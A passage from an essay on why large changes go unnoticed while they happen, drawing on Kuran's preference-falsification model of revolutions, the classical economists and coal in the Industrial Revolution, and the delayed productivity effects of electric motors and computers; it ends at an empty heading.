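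In the simplest version, f and F start at the same level and rise one for one with the size of each side, and N equals the closeness of the two positions. The person then changes sides when S reaches 1 − x, so someone whose private wish is 0.8 has a threshold of 20%. If the government adds an extra reward d for loyalty, or an equal penalty for opposition, the threshold rises to 1 − x + d/2. Easing repression therefore lowers everyone's threshold, even if nobody's wishes change.

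Thresholds interact in ways you can't see from their average. The first two rows below are Kuran's ten-person example from 1991, and the other two are variations on it.

| Thresholds of the ten people (%) | Average (%) | People who end up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 2 |
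| 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 18 | 1 |

In the first society, one person protests whatever the others do. That makes 10% of the population, but the next two people need to see 20% protesting, so the protest stops there. In the second society, one of those two needs only 10%. That person joins and brings the total to 20%, which is enough for the next person, who brings it to 30%. The protest grows this way until nine people have joined, leaving only the one who never will.

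Before the second person acts, one person protests and nine appear loyal in both societies, so they look the same from outside. They differ only by ten percentage points in one person's threshold, which a bad encounter with a policeman could cause. In the third society the same person's threshold also falls to 10%, but the next person's threshold is 30%, so the protest stops at two. People in the fourth society are much readier to revolt than those in any of the others, yet only one protests.

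Fear makes uprisings surprising in two ways. It hides what people want, which a trustworthy secret ballot could reveal. It also makes each person wait for others to act first, and a ballot would not show the order in which people would join, so an observer who knew that nine people in ten hated the government would still not know whether it was about to fall.

Kuran's model shows that a small shock can bring down a government that looks secure, but not that this is common. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tested the model in computer simulations, treats such cascades as possible but rare. Nobody can measure thresholds in a dictatorship, so it is easy to explain any uprising afterwards by assuming thresholds that would have produced it.

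### Why revolutions look inevitable afterwards

The historian Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that the French Revolution both took the world by surprise and was the inevitable outcome of a long process. Kuran argues that both impressions arise because people hide their grievances until the government weakens. Until then, observers see little sign of trouble. When people reveal their grievances all at once, they give later writers plenty of evidence for almost any theory of why the revolution had to happen.

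In late March 1917, within weeks of the tsar's fall, Lenin gave another lecture in Zurich. His notes for it include "A miracle" and the question of how the monarchy could fall in eight days. According to a report from the Marxists Internet Archive (1917), he answered that the most important cause was the rebellion of 1905–07. He may have been right, but the rebellion was just as well known in January, when it had not led him to predict the tsar's fall.

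People also explain the revolutions of 1989 in different ways. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Poles and Catholics like to stress the Polish pope's visits, while Germans and Hungarians single out the Hungarian communists who let East Germans escape across the border. Participants revise their own histories too. People who join late have reason to say they always opposed the old regime, and some of the Shah's advisers later claimed they had foreseen the revolution and bravely warned him.

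The first society in the table has almost the same grievances as the second, but no revolution. Grievances alone therefore can't show that a revolution was bound to happen. A historian would also have to look at countries where people were equally discontented and no revolution followed.

### Kurzman's objection

The sociologist Charles Kurzman agrees with Kuran that people in a revolution act on guesses about one another, but he disputes that they were hiding fixed preferences all along. "Preferences changed," he writes in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (2004).

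Kurzman's main example is Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran liberal opponent of the Shah. In early September 1978 Bazargan still favoured a constitutional monarchy and doubted that religious scholars could run a government. On 22 October he visited Khomeini near Paris and urged him to accept the Shah's offer of elections, but Khomeini refused. Bazargan was dismayed at how lightly Khomeini took the practical difficulties, but admired his certainty and joined him. Kurzman also quotes a leftist woman who decided that Islam was a great religion after seeing a huge demonstration, and a man whose wife had cared mainly about clothes from London a year before she became an Islamist activist.

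Such people could not have told a pollster their thresholds in 1977, even in complete safety, because they didn't know them. Kurzman says that although he studies revolutions, he couldn't say what he would do in one in his own country. He calls the mood in Iran confusion, meaning that people realised the usual rules had stopped working and no longer knew what to expect. In September 1977, Khomeini himself apologised for his old age and does not seem to have expected to live to see a revolution.

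Some of the testimony Kurzman collects fits Kuran's account better than his own. A cement factory worker recalled that he spoke up once he was certain the people were not for the Shah. An anonymous demonstrator said that after the shootings of 8 September, people lost their fear and "expressed their inside on the outside", which is a fair description of the end of preference falsification. Bazargan's case is ambiguous, because he may have changed his mind about what was possible rather than what he wanted. The leftist and the new activist are harder for Kuran to explain.

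Kuran's 1989 model takes private wishes as given, so the objection applies to it as written. He would probably reply that a conversion lowers a person's threshold for protesting just as a loss of fear does, and that protest then spreads in the same way. That reply would defend the mechanism but not the claim that the opposition had been there all along, waiting for a signal.

The disagreement affects what even a perfectly informed observer could have known. If Kuran is right, Danto's ideal chronicler, who can read minds, could have examined Iranians' thresholds in August 1978 and seen that a small push would bring down the Shah, though not whether the push would come. If Kurzman is right, the chronicler could not have seen this, because many of those thresholds did not yet exist. A trustworthy secret poll from before the revolution could help decide between them, but Kurzman notes that only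 "heroes, fools, and provocateurs" would have told a pollster in 1977 that they supported revolution.

Kurzman goes further and suggests that this confusion may rule out any explanation of the revolution. He asks why Iranians were still wondering what would happen next if some cause was strong enough to bring down the Shah. But Kuran's model implies that people will be confused, because each Iranian knew at most his own intentions and the result depended on everyone's.

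The two agree on imitation, and the evidence for it is fairly good. Kurzman cites surveys of a Dutch union movement in the 1970s, West German opponents of nuclear power in the 1980s and the East German revolution of 1989. In all of them, people who expected a larger turnout were more likely to take part. Enthusiasts may overestimate how many others will come, which would explain part of this pattern. In ordinary democratic elections, by contrast, researchers have found little sign that voters join the side they expect to win.

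### When the model fits a technology

The model assumes that people hide what they want because honesty is dangerous, and that what a person gains by acting depends on how many others act. Granovetter's version needs only the second assumption, so it applies more widely. Macy and Evtushenko list studies that apply related models to booing audiences, crime sprees and failed share offerings.

The second assumption fits some technologies well. A telephone is useless to its only owner and becomes more useful as more of his friends get one. Such a network can stall because the next buyers are waiting for slightly more users, then spread quickly after a small fall in price. Forecasters can misjudge its growth for the same reason they can't tell the first two societies in the table apart, even though the buyers aren't afraid.

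The assumption fits a pump that drains a mine much less well. The mine owner gains from the pump whether or not his neighbours buy one. He may wait to see whether theirs break down, but this only teaches him how well the pump works and doesn't make his own more useful. Enthusiasm can't make a bad pump work, whereas a government can fall because enough people believe that it will. Belief matters more in funding an invention, since investors watch one another and may all withdraw together.

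Fear plays a smaller part in most purchases than in uprisings, and sales leave records that anyone can count. But fear can still matter in a workplace. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may hide how much of their work a machine already does, which makes the machine look less important than it is. Managers who fear seeming backward may praise a machine they privately think is useless, which has the opposite effect. Anyone who expects a technology to surprise people as the Iranian revolution did should be able to say who is hiding their views or their use of it, and what they would lose by being open.

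## The Industrial Revolution and the economists who lived through it

During the Industrial Revolution, from about 1760 to 1850, coal, machines and factories began to replace muscle, wood and workshops in Britain. Three founders of economics lived through part of it. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, Thomas Malthus his *Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798, and David Ricardo his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1817. None of them thought growth could last long. According to *The classical economists* (2016), a chapter by the historian E. A. Wrigley, they saw no reason why most people should be better off after a period of growth than before it.

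The economists had a good argument for their view and weren't hiding a different opinion out of fear, as many of the Shah's subjects may have been.

### Why growth had to stop

Economists of the time thought that production needed land, labour and capital. A country could add to its labour and capital, but hardly to its land. In what Wrigley calls an organic economy, almost all energy and materials come from plants and animals, so land limits their supply as well as that of food. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2003) explains that a wood that supplied charcoal to an ironworks took up ground that could have grown grain for the ironworkers' bread. The horses that carried goods between towns ate fodder from fields that could have fed cows.

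A growing population had to farm worse land or work the same land harder, and either way each extra worker added less than the one before. Suppose ten men grow 100 sacks of wheat on good land and another ten grow 60 on the poorer land beside it. Total output rises by 60%, but output per man falls from 10 sacks to 8. This is the law of diminishing returns, which Ricardo stated most clearly. He thought high wages could not last, because the population would grow until wages fell back. The loss would be permanent because of "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land".

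Smith reached a similar conclusion from interest rates. The Dutch government could borrow at 2% and the English government at 3%, while rates in poorer Scotland and France were higher. He reasoned that a country uses up its best investments as it grows richer, so lenders have to accept lower interest. He thought Holland was close to having its "full complement of riches", and that England was a little further from it. In that state, wages and profits would both be very low.

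The Dutch record supported him. Wrigley shows that England in 1800 closely resembled the Netherlands about a century earlier, with about 40% of workers in farming in each case. But Dutch growth had since stalled, and the share of Dutch people living in towns of at least 5,000 fell from 34% in 1700 to just under 30% in 1800. An earlier boom in Britain had also faded. According to the Economics Observatory, trend growth in output was more than 0.8% a year between 1660 and 1710, but output per head then lost about a third of its gains by 1720.

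### How coal removed the limit

Wrigley argues that coal kept England from following the Dutch. Plants capture only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of the energy in sunlight. By the estimates he uses, the United Kingdom receives sunlight each year equal in energy to more than 22 billion tons of coal, but its plants could capture at most about 40 million tons' worth, and people could use only part of that. A country could temporarily use more energy than its plants captured each year by drawing on past growth. Felling century-old oaks used up a century of growth at once. The peat the Dutch burned had built up over thousands of years, and coal seams held the growth of millions of years.

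Wrigley's article for VoxEU gives estimates of energy use in England and Wales, from which the following shares come:

| Decade | Energy used per year (terajoules) | Share from coal |
|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 65,130 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 168,940 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 230,850 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 517,080 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 1,835,300 | 92% |

Coal use per head roughly doubled every half-century for three hundred years, so there was no sudden jump for anyone to notice.

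For most of that time coal replaced only firewood. It heated houses and salt pans, but its impurities spoiled iron, and ironmasters took many decades to learn to smelt with it. Most motive power still came from people and animals, which depended on farmland for food. The steam engine removed this limit by turning heat into motion. According to Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* (2005), a review of Wrigley's essays, matching the energy from coal in 1800 would have required fifteen million acres of woodland, nearly half the area of England.

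The economists' reasoning was sound for a country that lived off its land, but Britain was ceasing to be such a country. Some of the evidence was already visible. Coal supplied about three fifths of the country's energy in the 1750s, and Smith remarked in *The Wealth of Nations* that British manufactures had settled mainly where coal made fuel cheap. Like Darwin in the Welsh valley, he lacked a concept he needed. Nobody yet had an idea of energy that would let them measure a horse's oats and a load of coal in the same terms, and the theory of heat that explained the steam engine came only in the mid-nineteenth century.

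In 1776 steam engines did little except pump water, and nobody knew whether they would become cheap enough to do much more. If they hadn't, English growth might well have faded as Dutch growth had, and historians would now credit Smith with foresight.

John Stuart Mill, the leading economist of the mid-nineteenth century, is harder to excuse. Coal then supplied about nine tenths of the country's energy, but he argued that diminishing returns must eventually hold back manufacturing because all its materials came from the land. Wrigley adds that Mill also found reasons to be less gloomy.

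### How fast Britain grew

Historians used to think incomes rose fast enough during the Industrial Revolution for anyone living through it to notice. In *British Economic Growth* (1962), Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per head grew by 87% between 1760 and 1831. In 1985 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts published new estimates, from which Wrigley calculates growth of only 29% over the same years. One fault in the older figures was that Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to adjust for inflation.

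Both sides agree on how rich Britain was by 1850, so slower growth means it was already fairly rich in 1760. Its lead over its neighbours must have opened up earlier than people had thought. Crafts's figures also help to excuse Smith. They show output per head growing by 0.31% a year between 1700 and 1760, but by only 0.01% a year between 1760 and 1780, the period in which *The Wealth of Nations* appeared.

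Crafts and Knick Harley revised the estimates again in 1992, and Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published a new series in 2015. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports both, this time as output per worker.

| Estimate | Measure and period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole, 1962 | Output per head, 1760–1831 | 0.89% |
| Crafts, 1985 | Output per head, 1760–1831 | 0.36% |
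| Crafts and Harley, 1992 | Output per worker, 1780–1830 | 0.38% |
| Broadberry and colleagues, 2015 | Output per worker, 1780–1830 | 0.36% |
| Broadberry and colleagues, 2015 | Output per worker, 1830–1860 | 0.92% |

The last three estimates for the period before 1830 are so close that the old picture of a sudden surge looks clearly wrong. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, a survey of recent research, Crafts (2021) concludes that growth accelerated gradually, with no "take-off".

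Contemporaries had even less chance of noticing a change in wages. In Crafts's preferred series, real wages rose by 11.6% between 1770 and 1820, or about 0.2% a year. But the population grew by 1.13% a year over the same period, more than twice the rate the older economy could have sustained without a fall in wages. Crafts estimates that in earlier times such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. The best evidence that Malthus's rule was failing was therefore that wages had not fallen.

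To see this in 1798, Malthus would have needed to know how fast the population was growing and how much such growth usually lowered wages. Britain held its first census only in 1801. Before then, according to Riello and O'Brien's *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution* (2004), a significant minority of educated people believed that the population was standing still or shrinking.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) also finds a gradual change. It estimates that English productivity grew by 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. It attributes much of the faster growth in output to the falling importance of land in production, which fits Wrigley's account well. Wrigley thinks that output per head may have grown no faster in the century after 1750 than in the century before, but he finds it remarkable that growth did not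 slow down.

### How a small fast sector hides in the total

Slow average growth can conceal a part of the economy that is growing very quickly. Suppose that a new industry makes up 2% of output and grows by 10% a year, while everything else grows by 0.5%. To find total growth, one multiplies each growth rate by its share of output and adds the results:

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.69%

Without the new industry, growth would have been 0.5% instead of 0.7%. That difference is too small to distinguish from the effects of a good harvest or a war. But the industry's share of output rises every year, and so does its effect on total growth.

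| Year | New industry's share of output | Total growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 11.1% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 23.5% | 2.7% |

The economy's growth rate has nearly quadrupled in thirty years, although neither sector's rate has changed. Wrigley cites a more realistic version by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, in which a modern sector starts with 10% of output and grows by 4% a year, while the rest grows by 1%. The two sectors take about 75 years to become equal in size, and even then the whole economy grows by only 2.5% a year. The real modern sector was also small. Crafts reports that textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4% of workers in 1851.

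These examples leave out falling prices. Cotton cloth became much cheaper as mills produced more of it, so the industry's share of the nation's spending rose more slowly than its output. The examples also keep the fast sector's growth rate constant. If the new industry in the table slowed to 0.5% after ten years, total growth would immediately fall back to 0.5%, and no one could have predicted the slowdown from the first ten years' figures.

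Someone who looks directly at an industry can immediately see how fast it is changing, but still has to judge how long that pace will last. Readers of modern productivity figures have to make the same judgement. Smith and Ricardo had to make it too, although they had no national accounts to mislead them.

### The long wait for steam

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) used growth accounting to estimate how much steam power added to output per worker. He multiplied the growth in steam power per worker by the share of national income that steam engines earned, then added the savings from cheaper power. Between 1800 and 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but engines earned only 0.4% of national income. Multiplying the two gives less than 0.02 percentage points of growth a year.

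In the published version of these estimates, which Crafts reprinted in 2020, steam added 0.01 points a year up to 1800 and 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830. It then added 0.20 points a year from 1830 to 1850, with the first railways, and 0.41 points from 1850 to 1870.

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. By 1830 British steam engines had a combined capacity of 160,000 horsepower, no more than the country's water wheels. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a unit of steam power cost the same in 1830 as in 1800. Early engines worked at low pressure and wasted most of their fuel. A Newcomen engine, the type before Watt's, burned 30 pounds of coal to do work that took 12.5 pounds in a Watt engine and 5 in a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century. High pressure required strong boilers, and textile mills had no economical one until the 1840s.

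In 2003, Crafts estimated that the main effect of Watt's steam engine on productivity came about 80 years after the engine. His *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004) put the peak of that effect about 100 years after the invention. The corresponding delay for electricity in the United States was about 40 years.

Crafts's growth accounting measures what steam added to growth in each period. He makes clear that it doesn't estimate how the economy would have fared without steam, and it leaves out benefits to firms that didn't pay for them. He thinks those benefits were small before 1850, partly because inventors had developed all the main textile machines for other kinds of power. But if Wrigley is right, coal and steam mattered largely because they prevented a slowdown, which growth accounting can't measure. So steam's tiny contribution before 1830 shows that there was little to see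 in the economy as a whole, not that steam was unimportant.

### Who noticed

People in Paris knew within days that something enormous had happened in July 1789. Kennedy (2001) writes in *Hands hidden, change unseen* that for people of Adam Smith's time, political change was inescapable and fundamental economic change almost invisible. Patrick O'Brien and Giorgio Riello go further, writing in their survey that most of the population and the governing elite "seemed unaware of their times as an era of transition". Their examples include Jane Austen, Wordsworth, Coleridge, Keats, Shelley, Byron and Burke, as well as Smith, Malthus and Ricardo. They also cite research that found few diaries concerned with industry.

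The list of names is weaker evidence than it looks. Smith and Burke died before 1800, and Austen, Keats, Shelley, Byron and Ricardo died before 1830, when steam power was only just catching up with water power. Austen wrote about courtship among the country gentry, so we can infer little about what she knew from the lack of cotton mills in her novels.

Two poets of the period clearly noticed the Industrial Revolution. In his first speech in the House of Lords, in 1812, Byron opposed the death penalty for workers who smashed textile machinery. In *The Excursion* (1814), Wordsworth described a hamlet growing into a huge manufacturing town and called what he had lived to see "a new and unforeseen creation".

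Riello and O'Brien also set a standard that hardly anyone could have met. To know that they were in a transition towards the modern world, people would have needed knowledge of the future, which Danto's ideal chronicler lacks. A fairer test is whether they noticed machines and factories and thought them important.

By that test, many people did well. Riello and O'Brien credit Patrick Colquhoun and Robert Owen with some sense that society was breaking with its past. Colquhoun, a London magistrate, published a treatise on the wealth of the British Empire in 1814. Owen, who ran a large cotton mill in Scotland, wrote about the effects of the manufacturing system soon afterwards. Several writers celebrated Britain's technical lead, including Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers and wrote a book on the economics of machinery in 1832. A few economists even thought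 that machinery and steam might solve Malthus's problem.

Others saw the change and hated it. Robert Southey, the poet laureate, thought the manufacturing system produced "physical and moral evil, in proportion to the wealth it creates". In Riello and O'Brien's account, he, like most British commentators of the time, saw it as a dangerous departure from a better order and said little about where growth might lead.

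Ricardo also recognised that industry was changing the economy. In 1821 he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles*. He had previously thought that machines benefited every class, but he now argued that they could do workers serious harm. An employer who spends money on building a machine may have less left to pay wages, so his profits can rise while the demand for labour falls. But Ricardo still believed that the land must eventually bring growth to a halt, and he misjudged how far machines could take the economy.

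Foreigners may have found the change easier to see because they could compare Britain with home. Riello and O'Brien examined about 90 travel diaries and similar accounts, mostly from after 1815. Visitors marvelled at iron bridges, railways and Manchester's six-storey factories. But the French economist Michel Chevalier complained that they described what they saw and never asked how England had come to have it.

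Geography explains some of the British silence, because people in much of the country had little to notice. *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap* (Komlos, 2003) quotes the historian François Crouzet's view that the revolution took place in "a few small districts of England", mainly in Lancashire, Yorkshire and the Midlands. East Anglia and Westmorland didn't industrialise at all. The men who governed Britain lived mostly on country estates, spent seasons in London and Bath, and followed overseas trade more closely than industry.

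The places that did change changed a great deal. The number of hand-loom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850 as power looms replaced them. According to figures that Crafts quotes, their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805 and fell back to 75 by 1830. Between 1830 and 1832, farm labourers rioted as threshing machines took away their winter work. Surveys of poets and diarists are bound to miss much of what these people knew. Weavers could not have predicted a century of growth from the loss of their own livelihoods, but they knew better than most economists how quickly a machine could change a trade.

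### How the revolution got its name

English speakers began to use the term "industrial revolution" widely only towards the end of the nineteenth century, and Wrigley's chapter on *The classical economists* treats this as indirect evidence that contemporaries missed the change. But people can notice a change without naming it, and the term was already in use abroad.

Riello and O'Brien trace the term "industrial revolution" to French, Belgian and German observers, starting with Otto, a French diplomat who announced in 1799 that one had begun in France. Komlos suggests that Otto may have been right, since French output per head grew as impressively as Britain's in the eighteenth century. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui used the term in 1837. Friedrich Engels, whose family part-owned a cotton mill in Manchester, made it central to *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845).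 He wrote that the industrial revolution meant as much for England as the political revolution had for France.

Blanqui and Engels wrote long after Watt's patent but before the decades when, according to the statistics, steam added most to British productivity. Engels was badly wrong about some of what would follow, including the workers' uprising he thought was close, but he recognised the size of the change from what he could see in Manchester, without any figures for national output.

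The term "industrial revolution" became established in Britain largely through Arnold Toynbee, an Oxford historian whose lectures on the subject were published in 1884, after his death. Toynbee and the socialist historians who followed him used it to describe a catastrophe for the working class. Once Crafts and Harley had shown how slowly the economy grew, some historians wanted to drop the word "revolution". Komlos thinks this goes too far. The change was slow for a political revolution but very fast compared with earlier centuries, and output kept ahead of a population that was growing faster than ever.

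## Electric motors and computers: decades between invention and measured effect

American factories began using electric motors to run machinery around 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. When economists in the late 1980s wondered why computers had done so little for productivity, the economic historian Paul David replied that electric motors had once looked just as disappointing.

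### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traced the change through the engineering journals of the time. In most factories of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

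At first manufacturers simply replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement turned the old shafts and drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor. This approach was sensible because the owners could keep the existing shafts and change only what turned them.

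In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. A factory could then shut down one department without stopping the others, and it typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power usually made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving on coal lowered costs by less than 1%.

The larger gains came when manufacturers put a motor on each machine and took the shafts down. They could then arrange machines in the order the work passed between them, and run cranes through the space where the belts had been. The Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building. David and Wright (1999) point out in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that factories could also spread out over a single storey, with lighter walls that no longer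 had to support the shafts.

Some manufacturers knew about these gains very early. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised their reports to engineering societies. Output had often risen by 20 or 30%, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

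Little of this showed in the figures for manufacturing as a whole. The following table uses the figures for horsepower available to drive machinery and the two productivity indexes that Devine gives in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Share of power capacity that was electric | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
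|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Output per hour rose by 72% in the ten years after 1919. Over the previous thirty years of electrification, it had grown by about 1.3% a year, while output per unit of capital had fallen by more than a third. Someone judging from that record in 1919 could reasonably have concluded that motors were an expensive way of doing what steam engines already did.

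The shares in the table slightly overstate the spread of electric motors because they measure installed capacity. Giving each machine its own motor often required five to seven times as much total capacity as driving the same machines with one shared motor. Some of the later rise therefore came from extra horsepower on each machine.

### Why it took so long

David and Wright think the delay came mainly from owners having little reason to tear down steam-driven factories that still worked. Getting the full benefit of electric motors required a new building, and firms did not build many until the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good.

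Machines and the power supply also had to change. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan complained that toolmakers still designed machines for belts, and he called for a complete redesign, but a 1928 textbook described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. Electricity was also scarce and expensive at first. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own current for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought the current for 57% of it from power companies. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920.

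Engineers were a better guide than the statistics to where this was heading. In 1895 some of them already held what Crocker called the "extreme view" that every tool should have its own motor. By 1904, according to Devine, most observers expected separate motors to win for nearly all large tools. Engineers were less accurate about timing. One felt "perfectly confident" in 1904 that even very small machines would soon have their own motors, but a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926. A shoe factory in Maine kept using a motor to turn its old shafts until 1962.

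### What caused the surge of the 1920s

David and Wright measure total factor productivity, which is output divided by labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing it had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which a few inventions in a few trades would not have produced. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital.

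But other things changed besides electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' real hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher than ten years before. Employers had more reason to save labour and to keep reliable workers, and more of the young people they hired had been to high school.

Britain's experience suggests that electrification made a surge in productivity possible, but that much of the surge's size depended on other conditions, including how well firms managed and trained their workers. British factories electrified later than American ones but quickly, and had caught up by the end of the 1930s. Their capital also became more productive in every branch of manufacturing. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War. The comparison with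 the United States is rough, because Britain had lost export markets in the 1920s and had an overvalued currency.

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy and makes further inventions possible. David and Wright quote Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw's four criteria, which are that the technology has wide scope for improvement, has a broad range of uses, can go into many products and processes, and strongly complements other technologies. Lists of technologies that meet these criteria have grown to include the waterwheel, the laser and the factory system, and David and Wright worry that history may not be long enough for so many revolutions.

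The criteria are also hard to apply early, because they depend on how far a technology will improve and how many uses people will find for it. Most electric motors before 1885 produced less than one horsepower. Danto's ideal chronicler could have described every one of them without knowing that they belonged to a general-purpose technology.

### Solow's remark and David's answer

Robert Solow's famous remark about computers was an aside in a book review. In *We'd Better Watch Out*, Solow (1987) reviewed a book by the political scientists Cohen and Zysman on the decline of American manufacturing. He observed that what everyone felt to be a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, even in Japan, and added, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *Solow's computer age quote*, the blogger Yoram traced the sentence to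 the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987. Many writers, including David, have credited it to the New York Review of Books, which published no issue on that date.

Solow's remark described the statistics correctly. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997. Solow did not predict that computers would never help. His remark gave rise to the productivity paradox, the puzzle of why growth in measured output per hour does not speed up even when a new technology is in wide use.

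One answer was that there were still too few computers to matter. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that computer hardware grew by about 17% a year between 1987 and 1993 and earned 0.9% of national income, while software grew by 15% and earned 0.7%. Because those shares of income were so small, hardware and software together added only about 0.26 percentage points to annual economic growth. Early steam power barely shows in the British totals for the same reason. David accepted that this answer might be right, but it did not explain why productivity growth had collapsed in the first place.

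Others thought that the statistics missed real improvements, or that enthusiasts had oversold the computer. David (1990) argued instead, in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that the economy was early in a long transition, as it had once been with the dynamo, or electric generator. Computers supplied about 0.6% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8% in 1990. By David's reckoning, the economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as factories had been electrified around 1900, two decades before their productivity surged.

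He also explained why the wait might be long. Suppose a new method cuts costs by 20%. Each additional tenth of production that switches to it lowers average costs by two points, so productivity grows fastest when firms are switching fastest, usually about halfway through. Each two-point cut is also proportionally larger as costs fall, so the peak comes slightly after the halfway mark. American factories passed the halfway mark around 1920.

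In the 1980s general-purpose personal computers replaced office machines built for one task, such as word processors. Firms often used them as terminals for the mainframes they already owned, so they paid for both, much as factories with group drive had paid for both motors and shafts. Someone who wrote a letter on a computer could spend the time saved on choosing formats and looking after files and equipment. David thought few firms had reorganized their work around the new machines.

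Some of the resemblance between motors and computers is less exact than it looks. David found that they spread at almost the same rate, 26.2% a year for motors on the factory floor between 1899 and 1914 and 26.4% for the computer's share of equipment services between 1979 and 1997. But his computer data stopped in 1992, and he extrapolated the 1997 figure. Over the measured years alone, the rate was about 31% a year.

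David himself didn't rely much on the match, and warned that such matches are usually coincidences. He had already written in a working paper (David 1989) that the analogy would have many limitations if people took it very literally. He claimed only that in 1990 it was too soon to be disappointed. The history of the dynamo did not show that a surge in productivity would follow, or when.

### The surge after 1995 and Gordon's doubts

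A surge in productivity did follow. According to later official figures, output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Growth then slowed to about half that rate.

During the first years of the surge, people disagreed about whether anything was happening. In July 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the country was experiencing a "perhaps once-in-a-century" event, in testimony that David quotes. In 1997 the economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt called their sceptical paper on the subject "Waiting for Godot". At about the same time, the newsletter Left Business Observer noted that the 1990s had the weakest productivity growth of the five decades it compared, and concluded that, with rare exceptions, computers were not helping service industries.

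The published figures supported the sceptics. Those released in 1998 still showed output per hour growing by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996. By January 2000 David could see that productivity growth had sped up since 1997, but most optimistic economists were still waiting to see whether it would last. Solow changed his mind that spring. He told the New York Times, "You can now see computers in the productivity statistics," according to a reader who quotes the interview on Yoram's page.

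The economist Robert Gordon did not think that computers were as important as electricity. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), he attributed part of the speed-up in productivity growth to the economic boom. He attributed the rest to durable-goods manufacturing, which included computer manufacturing, and found no revival in the other 88% of the private economy. If he was right, American firms had become much more productive at making computers, but using them had not made firms much more productive at other work.

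Electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water changed how people lit their homes, travelled, washed and kept food. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon argued that computers had changed a much narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and the handling of information.

Events after 2000 went against Gordon's reading of the boom. Productivity kept growing fast through the 2001 recession, and by then retailers and wholesalers were sharing in the gains. His broader comparison has held up better. The surge that began in 1919 opened an era of fast growth that lasted, by David and Wright's account, into the 1970s, while the surge of the 1990s lasted about a decade.

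Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues give Gordon some support in *Return of the Solow Paradox*. They test the popular belief that computers had long since resolved the paradox by looking at American manufacturers that used information technology. They found only limited signs of faster productivity growth in the industries that used it most, and none after the late 1990s. Where output per worker rose faster in these industries, it rose because employment fell even more than output.

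### The productivity J-curve

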